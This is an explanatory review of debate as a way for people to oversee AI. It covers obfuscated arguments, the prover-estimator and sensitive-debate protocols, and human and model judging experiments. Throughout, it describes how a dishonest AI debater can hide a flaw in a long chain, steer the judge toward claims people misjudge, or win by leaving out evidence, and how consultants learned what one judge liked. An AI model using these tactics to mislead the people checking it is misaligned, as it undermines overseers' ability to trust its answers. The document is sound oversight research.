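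A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument about one physics question and already had around 30 steps. The widest disagreement at any final step was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. They also considered letting the honest debater argue that a suspicious-looking argument deserves no trust until someone checks all of it. But an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into an argument a layperson can check.

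Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the problem may be less severe than it seemed to them.

The more likely an opponent is to find a flaw if there is one, the more the judge should trust an argument that survives the debate. Suppose the judge initially gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound. If an opponent with a 1% chance of finding a flaw finds none, that probability should rise only to 50.3%. If the opponent had a 90% chance of finding a flaw, it should rise to 91%. The OpenAI team's rules didn't account for this difference and treated an argument as correct when the opponent couldn't show a flaw.

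### Putting the chain in one speech

One-shot arguments can also hide a flaw. A dishonest debater can put the same 100 steps in a single speech, and the opponent, who hasn't seen them, can't question any of them. The chance that the opponent exposes the flaw falls from 1 in 100 to almost nothing. An ordinary mistake, which the opponent would have spotted at once in a debate, also goes unanswered.

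The one-shot format does avoid falsely reassuring the judge, since nobody has tried to refute the chain and failed. The judge also reads the honest side's own case, which may be simpler. On the pipes question, the argument about perpetual motion might well beat the one from Bernoulli's principle. Barnes and colleagues considered this but decided not to rely on it. They expected judges outside their own field to be better at checking one small claim than at weighing two large arguments. Judges in a multi-round debate can also read the honest side's case.

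A reader of *Debate update* suggested a compromise in which both sides first write out their complete arguments, then read each other's and quote from them. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only if the whole argument is short enough to write down. An argument of 100 steps is short enough, and the honest debater can read them all and find the bad one if each step is easy to check by itself. But if each step rests on 100 further steps, and each of those on 100 more, the argument ends in a million claims, which is too many to write down.

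The doubly-efficient protocol of 2024 avoids obfuscation because it also requires a complete written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this requirement can be a problem, because a model's reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long for the model to produce. Barnes and Christiano similarly argued that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, which is NP with a judge who may also toss coins. Theorists expect MA to be much smaller than PSPACE.

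### Making the prover find the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed which debater has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of picking one to attack. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the next round is about that subclaim. They continue until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge directly.

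Against the 100-step chain, Bob can give every step a 99% probability of being true. Alice has to show that he is wrong about a particular step, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she picks a step at random and says 99% is too low, the step will turn out to be true 99 times in 100, as Bob predicted, so on average she gains nothing. Bob therefore wins if nobody can find the flaw, whereas in the earlier debates the side making the argument won.

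An honest Alice with a sound chain of 100 steps has the same difficulty. Bob can lower the probability of each step by one percentage point, and together these small doubts are enough to defeat the conclusion. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect the truth of the main claim. For example, a programmer whose code depends on 100 delicate steps would need to provide enough tests to show that it probably works even if Bob doubts each test a little.

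Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win the protocol against any Bob if she can find one stable way to break the problem into subclaims she can solve. They also proved that if Alice is dishonest, an honest Bob can win on average with not much more computing effort than hers, even when her argument is unstable and obfuscated. An unstable argument for a true answer therefore loses too, which makes the method less useful but doesn't let false answers through.

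The guarantee for Bob assumes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice first commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response to it. Bob works out his probabilities by repeatedly playing a copy of Alice against herself, so his winning strategy depends on hers and may have to change whenever she learns something new. That strategy wins on average over many questions, not on each one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

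### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI summer symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play this game using multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of several thousand words. The prover and estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. The prover broke down the claim that a particular answer was correct, the estimator gave probabilities, and the prover chose where to go next. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

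Training ran for up to 100 iterations with three debates per question. After each iteration, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave a subclaim and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false). Every fifth iteration, they updated the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct answers.

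Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's behaviour barely changed, so freezing it would probably have made little difference. Runs with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models did no better, with prover rewards near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were close to 50% at every level even though it could read the passage.

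Guan and Hou compare these results with the theory's assumptions and find that the estimator was not well calibrated, the prover's breakdowns were not stable, neither side found its best response, and the judge's feedback was noisy. They conclude that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that is good on paper, and call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't settle this, because the models were tiny by 2026 standards, the debates were shallow, and the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations. The prover also hardly changed, so the results reveal little about what a capable one would learn to do. Guan and Hou never gave the models arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the protocol's defence against obfuscation remains untested. They did show that rewards based on the theory aren't enough to make two weak models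 play the game well.

### What each extra level costs

Li and colleagues' sensitive-debate protocol, published in October 2026, covers the same stable arguments with simpler rules. Bob either objects that Alice's argument is too fragile or disputes a randomly chosen subclaim. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which one is false.

The measure of fragility is fractional block sensitivity, written $\rho$. Give each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of at least zero. Then consider every set $B$ of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. The weights in each such set must add up to at least 1, and $\rho$ is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

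$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every such } B.$$

Bob picks each subclaim with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims form one of these sets, so he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false one. In the 100-step chain, a single false step reverses the conclusion, so every step needs a weight of 1 and $\rho$ is 100. In the example of the published papers, if Alice counts 66 of 99 as support, her conclusion fails only if at least 17 of the 66 are false. Each therefore needs a weight of only 1/17, and $\rho$ is about 3.9.

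Bob has to pick correctly again at every level, so over $d$ levels his chance of catching a lie is at least $1/\rho^d$. Repeating the debate with new random choices raises it. With three levels of the same kind of argument, the formula gives these guarantees:

| Argument at each level | $\rho$ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 3.9 | 1 in 59 | About 270 |
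| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 576,000 |
| All 100 steps must hold | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 4.6 million |

In the first case, a few hundred debates replace checking almost a million claims. In the last, checking all million claims would be quicker than debating. Depth helps when an argument has more evidence than it needs, because Bob can ignore most of it. If every claim has to be right, each extra level gives Alice another place to hide the flaw.

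This protocol also has stronger guarantees than the prover-estimator version. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that each honest player can win with the same strategy whatever the other does, although Bob needs enough repetitions. The guarantee holds for every individual question. Li and colleagues expect this game to be easier to train, but they haven't tried it.

They also proved that the protocol is instance-optimal, which means that no other method can do substantially better on any single question. If the best breakdown of a question has sensitivity $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, any method needs on the order of $\rho^d$ human judgements to find a flaw reliably. For the plain 100-step chain, a checker needs at least 80 checks to be right 90% of the time, whether the chain is sound or flawed. This limit holds even if the checker sees the whole argument from the start and can question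 Alice freely, so neither one long speech nor a better order of questions would avoid it.

The proof assumes that human judgement is a black box and that the person is asked a different question for each final claim. Li and colleagues leave open whether a method could do better by using more knowledge of how people reach their verdicts, or by exploiting the limits on Alice's computing power.

### When the judge gets the last claim wrong

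Both protocols define the right answer by human judgements of the claims at the bottom of the argument. If people consistently misjudge some of those claims, the resulting conclusion still counts as correct under the theorems.

Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with, since several judges can look at the same claim, but systematic mistakes are harder. Suppose a judge gets the same 1% of claims wrong every time. An argument that ends in a million claims might contain 10,000 such mistakes, and a dishonest debater needs to reach only one. In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses where the debate goes, so she can steer it to a claim she expects the judge to get wrong. In sensitive debate, Bob makes that choice at random, but Alice still decides how to break up the problem and can build her case from false claims that people tend to accept.

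*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. It cites evidence that even trained judges show anchoring (giving too much weight to early information), hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning. Model judges also make one-sided errors. In 14 of the 20 conditions that Elasky and colleagues examined, at least 70% of the judge's mistakes were acceptances of a wrong answer from the proposer.

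An obvious remedy is to have several judges vote. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested this with small language models judging whether answers were correct. The best single judge scored 89.55%, and the best three-judge jury from the top five models scored 89.61%. With independent errors, such a jury would have scored about 97%. Voting barely helped because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. A panel chosen for having different weaknesses might gain more, but choosing it requires knowing which cases each judge gets wrong, and nobody knows that in actual use.

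## What happened when people judged?

How much these shared errors matter depends on how well people judge debates. Two early experiments tested this on hard reading questions, and in both, the arguments made no measurable difference to how well people judged.

### One argument for each answer

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested one-shot independent arguments. The questions, mostly about science-fiction stories, came from QuALITY, the test that Guan and Hou later used for training. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three short excerpts as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if the answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

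The judges were 194 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds per question, with the whole story on the screen. They saw only the story in one condition, the story and the excerpts in another, and the story, the excerpts and the arguments in a third.

On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and was also the one careful readers found most tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. On the other questions, too, judges did best with the excerpts but no arguments and worst with the story alone.

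Many judges may barely have read the arguments. The median judge took 54 seconds with only the excerpts and 57 seconds when they also had the arguments, although two full-length arguments would take most people over half a minute to read. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. Every ten extra words in an argument also made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, even though arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones.

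Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might have failed because they were independent. Perhaps judges needed to see each side point out flaws in the other's case.

### Adding a reply

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this six months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They reused the original arguments and hired new writers to answer them. In a sample they checked, about 90% of the replies for right answers and 85% of those for wrong ones clearly addressed the argument they were meant to answer.

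This time the 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could read the story. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the replies. For comparison, they also judged questions twice with only the story and excerpts. Judges could abstain, and there were two payment schemes. Abstaining earned them more on average when they were less than 60% sure under the first scheme, and less than 75% sure under the second.

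| Abstain below | Material besides the story | Right, first verdict | Right, second verdict | Wrong, first verdict | Wrong, second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Excerpts | 74.8% | 74.8% | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| 60% | Excerpts and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% | 20.4% | 20.7% |
| 75% | Excerpts | 63.3% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| 75% | Excerpts and arguments | 60.6% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

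Under the stricter scheme, correct verdicts rose by 4.1 points after the judges read the replies. They also rose by 3.4 points when judges saw no arguments and judged a second time, which leaves 0.7 points for the replies. Under the looser scheme, the same subtraction gives −0.6 points. Neither the arguments nor the replies had a statistically significant effect.

An example from the study suggests why. The question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the right answer already points out in the opening argument that the story never mentions bounty hunters. In reply to the other side, the writer repeats this and adds that the masters want to study the passengers. A judge with the story on the screen could have checked both points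 without either writer's help.

### Why the replies may have had nothing to do

Judges in the second experiment were right about three-quarters of the time without any arguments. Rebuttal can only help judges whose answers were influenced by the opening speeches. If these judges were getting their answers from the story and the excerpts instead, showing them that an argument was weak would give them no reason to change their minds.

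The arguments may have misled some judges. Under the looser payment scheme, wrong verdicts rose from 17.1% to 20.4% with the arguments, and the replies did not bring the rate back down. This is slight evidence against rebuttal, but the rise could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also couldn't test whether expecting a reply keeps debaters honest. The first group of writers produced their arguments for a one-shot study, so they had no reason to worry that an opponent would expose a misleading excerpt. Nobody had to defend an argument after the reply either.

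In their pilot, Parrish and colleagues hid the story until the judges had given one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the replies, so the judges had to depend on the debaters. They used the pilot to choose judges and set time limits, and then gave the judges the story in the main experiment.

### Longer debates with the story hidden

Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They used harder QuALITY questions and never showed the judge the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

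Both debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, and after that they took turns. A speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. After each round the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and chose whether to stop. The judge's score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Another round costs only 0.05, but a judge who ends up 95% sure of the wrong answer scores below −4.

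| Setting | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| Debate between two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

With human debaters, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debates than in consultancies (p = 0.04). The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

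The ten-point gap is only just statistically significant, and the experiment wasn't perfectly controlled. Debates began in February and consultancy in June, so judges had more practice with debates. The gap was still only just significant after an adjustment for who was judging (p = 0.049).

Debate's advantage also came from having an opponent rather than more rounds, since consultancies had multiple rounds too and ran longer than the debates. Judges were right more often in debates even though debaters revealed only 61% as much of the story as consultants did. Michael and colleagues think this is because judges could trust claims that a well-informed opponent had left unrefuted. That is plausible, but the experiment had no double consultancy, so it can't show how much of the benefit would have come from reading a second, independent case.

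Another round of debate can't add much if the debaters use it to repeat themselves. The GPT-4 debates lasted longer than the human ones, but 35% of the text quoted in them had already been quoted, compared with 3% in the human debates. Judges also rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents on a five-point scale, giving GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and people 2.5. Judges were six percentage points less accurate with GPT-4 than with people, but that difference could be due to chance.

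### What else changed

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why their debates might have helped when the earlier ones didn't. Debaters always had to expect another reply, which discouraged lies. Judges could ask about whatever confused them, and they couldn't fall back on skimming the story. Debater skill also differed between the earlier debates and these.

| | Arguments with one reply (October 2022) | Debates at New York University (2023) |
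|---|---|---|
| Story | On the screen for up to five minutes | Hidden |
| Quotations | Judges could look them up in the story | Verified, and the judge's only view of the story |
| Questions from the judge | None | After every round |
| Length | One argument and one reply per side | Until the judge stopped |
| Debaters | Freelance writers, with new writers for the replies | Mostly experienced competitive debaters, defending their own cases |

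Judge questions are probably the least important of these. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could intervene in a debate between models or only read the finished transcript. But when Michael and colleagues ran pilots with human debaters and no judge questions, the debaters sometimes argued over the same point repeatedly, or stopped too early because they thought they had already won.

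Hiding the story from the judge probably matters much more, because the judge then can't see any evidence the debaters leave out. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and an opponent could have supplied it.

The mistaken verdicts in debates offer a little evidence about rounds. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped after the first round, before either side could reply. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round. But there were only about 24 mistaken verdicts, so this is about six debates. Judges also tend to stop early when the answer looks obvious, and often it is. Six mistakes would be alarming if only ten debates had ended after one round, but not if fifty had.

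Another round would not have fixed every mistake either. In 38% of the mistakes, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had already made. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. More rounds give the judge and the honest debater another chance to correct these errors, but they also give the dishonest debater another chance to mislead the judge.

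### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on COVID-19, a subject people already have views on, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to decide whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. Debate and consultancy both lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

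In 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. In 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Much of debate's advantage came from judges keeping answers that were already right. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptical judges, final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

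*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. One question was whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research that came to nothing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. Each wrote three speeches of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time within each round. There was no hidden text. Judges gave an answer, read the debate and answered again.

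The study covers 507 human decisions in five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), with 19 switching from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Among 80 people in consultancies, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

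The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, which left it more room to improve, and 92 people guessing at random would match its final score about 9% of the time. Two other groups in the study read the same kind of debate before a discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This improvement is smaller but more believable, and it leaves the judges clearly above chance.

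Model judges had mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The stronger models' training data probably included most of the facts, so a debate could improve their accuracy less than it could improve people's, and a persuasive false argument could reduce it more.

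### Putting several judges together

Carro and colleagues also sorted their human judges into 72 groups of three after the experiment and worked out how each group would have voted. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it when votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, and from 43.1% to 62.5% with a simple majority.

These gains look larger than the individual ones partly because of how voting works. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability

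$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

Majority accuracy is below individual accuracy $p$ when $p$ is under one half and above it when $p$ is over one half. The debate raised the average judge's accuracy in these groups by 13 points, from below one half to above it. If individual accuracy rises from 45% to 58%, majority accuracy rises from 43% to 62%, a gain of 19 points.

In one of the experiments, discussion did not improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four people who had read a debate talked it over in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

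In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion seemed to favour the wrong side. The researchers had prompted some copies to start with a true belief about the subject and others with a false one. In panels of three, minority judges with the true belief gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief gave up a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed when the panel combined different models. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The difference between uniform and mixed panels is statistically solid for seven judges but not for three. The judges were also models with planted beliefs, so we can infer little from the result about how a group of people would behave.

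### One round against several

The October 2022 experiment was the only one in which the same people gave a verdict both before and after the two sides replied to each other. It found no benefit from one reply, but the opening arguments hadn't helped either. The later experiments give fairly good evidence that people judge better when the person arguing has an opponent than when a consultant argues alone, but they don't show whether the opponent needs to reply.

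It is hard to compare rounds in the New York University debates because judges chose whether to go on to a second round. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. fixed the number of rounds at three and asked for the final verdict at the end. In Carro et al.'s debates, the first round is a complete one-shot debate, so a direct test would have one group of judges stop there and another read all three rounds. A third group could read a double consultancy of the same length as the full debate, to control for the extra text.

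If accuracy were 60% after one round and 65% after three, such a test would need around 1,500 human judges per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even a ten-point difference would take about 350 per format, more than the total number of people who read a debate on their own question in Carro and colleagues' study. Model judges are much cheaper, and Arnesen and colleagues have used one to compare one-round and two-round debates directly.

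## How much do rebuttals add when models judge?

When a model judges, researchers can change one part of the format and keep the rest the same. Arnesen and colleagues did this in 2024 to find out why debate beats consultancy. Their debaters were versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model that is very weak by current standards. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. It answered 433 hard questions about QuALITY stories it couldn't read.

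| Format | Judge accuracy | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | The judge also scores a case for the other answer, separately |
| Double consultancy | 75% | The judge reads both cases together |
| Two-round debate | 77% | Each side has read the other's opening, and has trained against an opponent |

In single consultancy, the judge hears the case for only one answer and has to estimate how strong the other case would have been. Suppose the family in the story really are missionaries. After hearing only the missionary consultant, the judge gives that answer a probability of 70%. After hearing only the money consultant, it gives the money answer 60%, which leaves 40% for the missionaries. Only the first verdict is right, so single consultancy scores 50% on this question. Ensembled consultancy averages 70% and 40% to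 get 55% for the missionaries, so its verdict is right. The judge favoured whichever consultant it heard too strongly, and averaging cancels much of that error. The four-point gain might have been larger with a judge that had no extra training, since GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time before it was trained further.

Double consultancy adds another three points by letting the judge compare the two cases directly. For example, the judge can check whether Reba's remark about having babies or Grampa's boast about money explains the journey.

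Hearing the other side accounts for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate, so the replies can account for about two at most.

Nearly all of that two-point difference comes from the harder questions. Arnesen and colleagues called a question hard if an early version of the debater, allowed to pick a side, picked the wrong one, which happened about a third of the time. The judge scored 82.5% with debate and 82.2% with double consultancy on easy questions, and 65.7% and 62.0% on hard ones. Replies might matter more when the right answer is harder to identify, but a second experiment suggests a different cause for the gap.

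### The same transcript format, trained differently

Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for single-round debates, in which neither side can reply. The judge was as accurate with these as with two-round debates, although it read half as many speeches. This suggests that replies did not produce debate's lead over double consultancy, which should otherwise have disappeared in the single-round debates.

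A one-round debate and a double consultancy with one speech per side look identical to the judge, which was equally accurate with both at the start of training. But from about halfway through training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant. The difference was statistically significant against all but the last consultant version.

Their explanation is that an opponent makes tricks such as repetition and leaving out evidence less rewarding during training. A consultant that uses them can still persuade a judge who sees nothing else, but the same speech looks weak beside a well-documented case for the other answer. Training against an opponent therefore rewards a model more for finding good evidence.

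The quotations fit this explanation. As the two-round debaters trained, they quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, although their figures varied so much that this trend was barely significant. The debaters' skills also carried over to a new judge. Their win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who seem to have been learning what one particular judge liked.

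By the end of training, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The judge's four speeches therefore contained little more evidence than two would have, which makes double consultancy a weaker control for length. Some of debate's two-point lead may come from new quotations.

The experiment could still have missed a small benefit from rebuttal. With 433 questions, the measured accuracy of each model version is uncertain by about four points either way.

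The sample debate suggests why the benefit would be small. Both debaters start their replies by accusing their opponent of misinterpreting a quotation. Either side could say this whichever answer was true, and a judge who can't read the story has no good way to tell which accusation is fair.

### Three rounds against one

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study covered many more kinds of question, drawing 128 questions from each of nine sets. In the extractive tasks, only the debaters could read the source article. In the closed tasks, which included science, arithmetic and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. One set combined text with images, which the judge could also see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

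Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues had already found the same for QuALITY stories.

How much we can learn about rebuttals from this depends on the task. On closed questions, judges gained little from debate as a whole. Compared with answering alone, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Debate had no clear benefit on the image questions either. If a three-round debate barely improves judges' accuracy, removing two of the rounds can't reduce it much.

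The extractive tasks are a better test because debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B on them. But a debater with the article can often quote the decisive sentence straight away. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this may be why extra rounds don't help on QuALITY. They also point out that Khan and colleagues' judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. People showed a similar pattern in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment.

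The debaters did have instructions to rebut. In round two they were to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, and in round three they were to answer the opponent's criticisms. Each speech had a limit of 150 words.

The researchers also compared simultaneous speaking with sequential speaking, in which Bob gets an extra chance to reply and Alice never gets to answer his last speech. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Bob's speeches came after Alice's in the transcript in both versions, so the comparison changed what Bob knew but not the order in which the judge read the speeches.

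Average accuracy can also hide an unfair advantage. If the last reply helps Bob equally whether he is right or wrong, it will correct some verdicts and make about as many others wrong. The average will then barely move, even if the last word affects many debates.

Some judges failed to use good rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates in which the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were logic puzzles, where the judge gets a list of facts and rules and has to decide which of two chains of reasoning is valid. In 11 of those, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument.

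The other 12 were questions about common misconceptions. Six were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. In two more, it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The remaining four had various causes, including poor arguments from the honest side.

These judges normally answered without writing out any reasoning, which may have made rebuttals harder for them to check. But asking them to reason first either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues guess that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and gave less weight to better reasoning from the debaters.

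### One critique, with or without a reply

Elasky and colleagues tested much stronger models in May 2026 and let the judge see the whole problem. A proposer wrote a computer program or solved a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer. In the full debate, each then wrote two more speeches, which the openings-only version left out. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its answer in two speeches.

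The programs came from 976 competition problems, and hidden tests determined whether each program was correct. The 120 puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. Every square of the answer has to be right.

Full debate helped in three of the five debater-judge pairings. The table shows gains in macro-F1, multiplied by 100. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates and numbers of changed verdicts.

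| Debater → judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy | Verdicts unchanged by rebuttals | Wrong verdicts put right | Right verdicts made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 96.3% | 14 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 99.2% | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 94.1% | 4 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 93.6% | 37 | 26 |
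| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 86.6% | 67 | 65 |

On the three pairings where debate helped, the judge did about as well without the rebuttals as with them. Across all five pairings, the rebuttals changed 239 of 3,185 verdicts, 123 for the better and 116 for the worse, a net gain of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy. Allowing for chance, the true average effect probably lies between a loss of 0.7 points and a gain of 1.2. This estimate is much more precise than those from the 2024 experiments, although most of the evidence comes from code.

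In the pairing with Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, the rebuttals changed 132 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting the answer to accepting it. These changes were wrong about as often as they were right, so comparing averages without also counting changed verdicts would understate how much the rebuttals influenced this judge.

After reading rebuttals, a judge sometimes reasoned its way from a correct verdict to a wrong one. Elasky and colleagues looked at programs that the Qwen3.5-35B judge had accepted after a favourable critique but rejected after the full debate, although both debaters said the programs were correct. The judge tended to invent counterexamples, often making arithmetic errors. When judging another correct program, it described a bug that would corrupt the end of a list, but the line just above the supposed bug prevented this.

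The extra speeches also raise the cost. Excluding the original answer, a critique and verdict from the Gemini models cost about $0.13 per puzzle, and a full debate cost $0.49. For the Claude models, the figures were $0.76 and $1.55. For code with the larger Qwen models, they were about $0.02 and $0.06.

### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues argue that a critique helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the criticism instead of just repeating it.

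On code with the larger Qwen models, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.66 when it saw only the answer. The critic's was about 0.86, based on the published counts, so the judge could gain a lot by using the critique. In each of the three successful pairings, judges that read the critique scored within three points of the critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, or only slightly better.

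A critic can be much better at checking answers than at finding them and still give the judge no information that the judge couldn't have worked out alone. All five critics were better at checking. They solved between 60% and 74% of the problems on their own, but correctly classified between 76% and 91% of proposed answers.

The researchers also reran the judging with a stronger judge, and with a simpler prompt that left out several instructions to be sceptical and look for counterexamples. Qwen3.5-122B was both proposer and critic in every run. The table gives macro-F1.

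| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Answer and its defence | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

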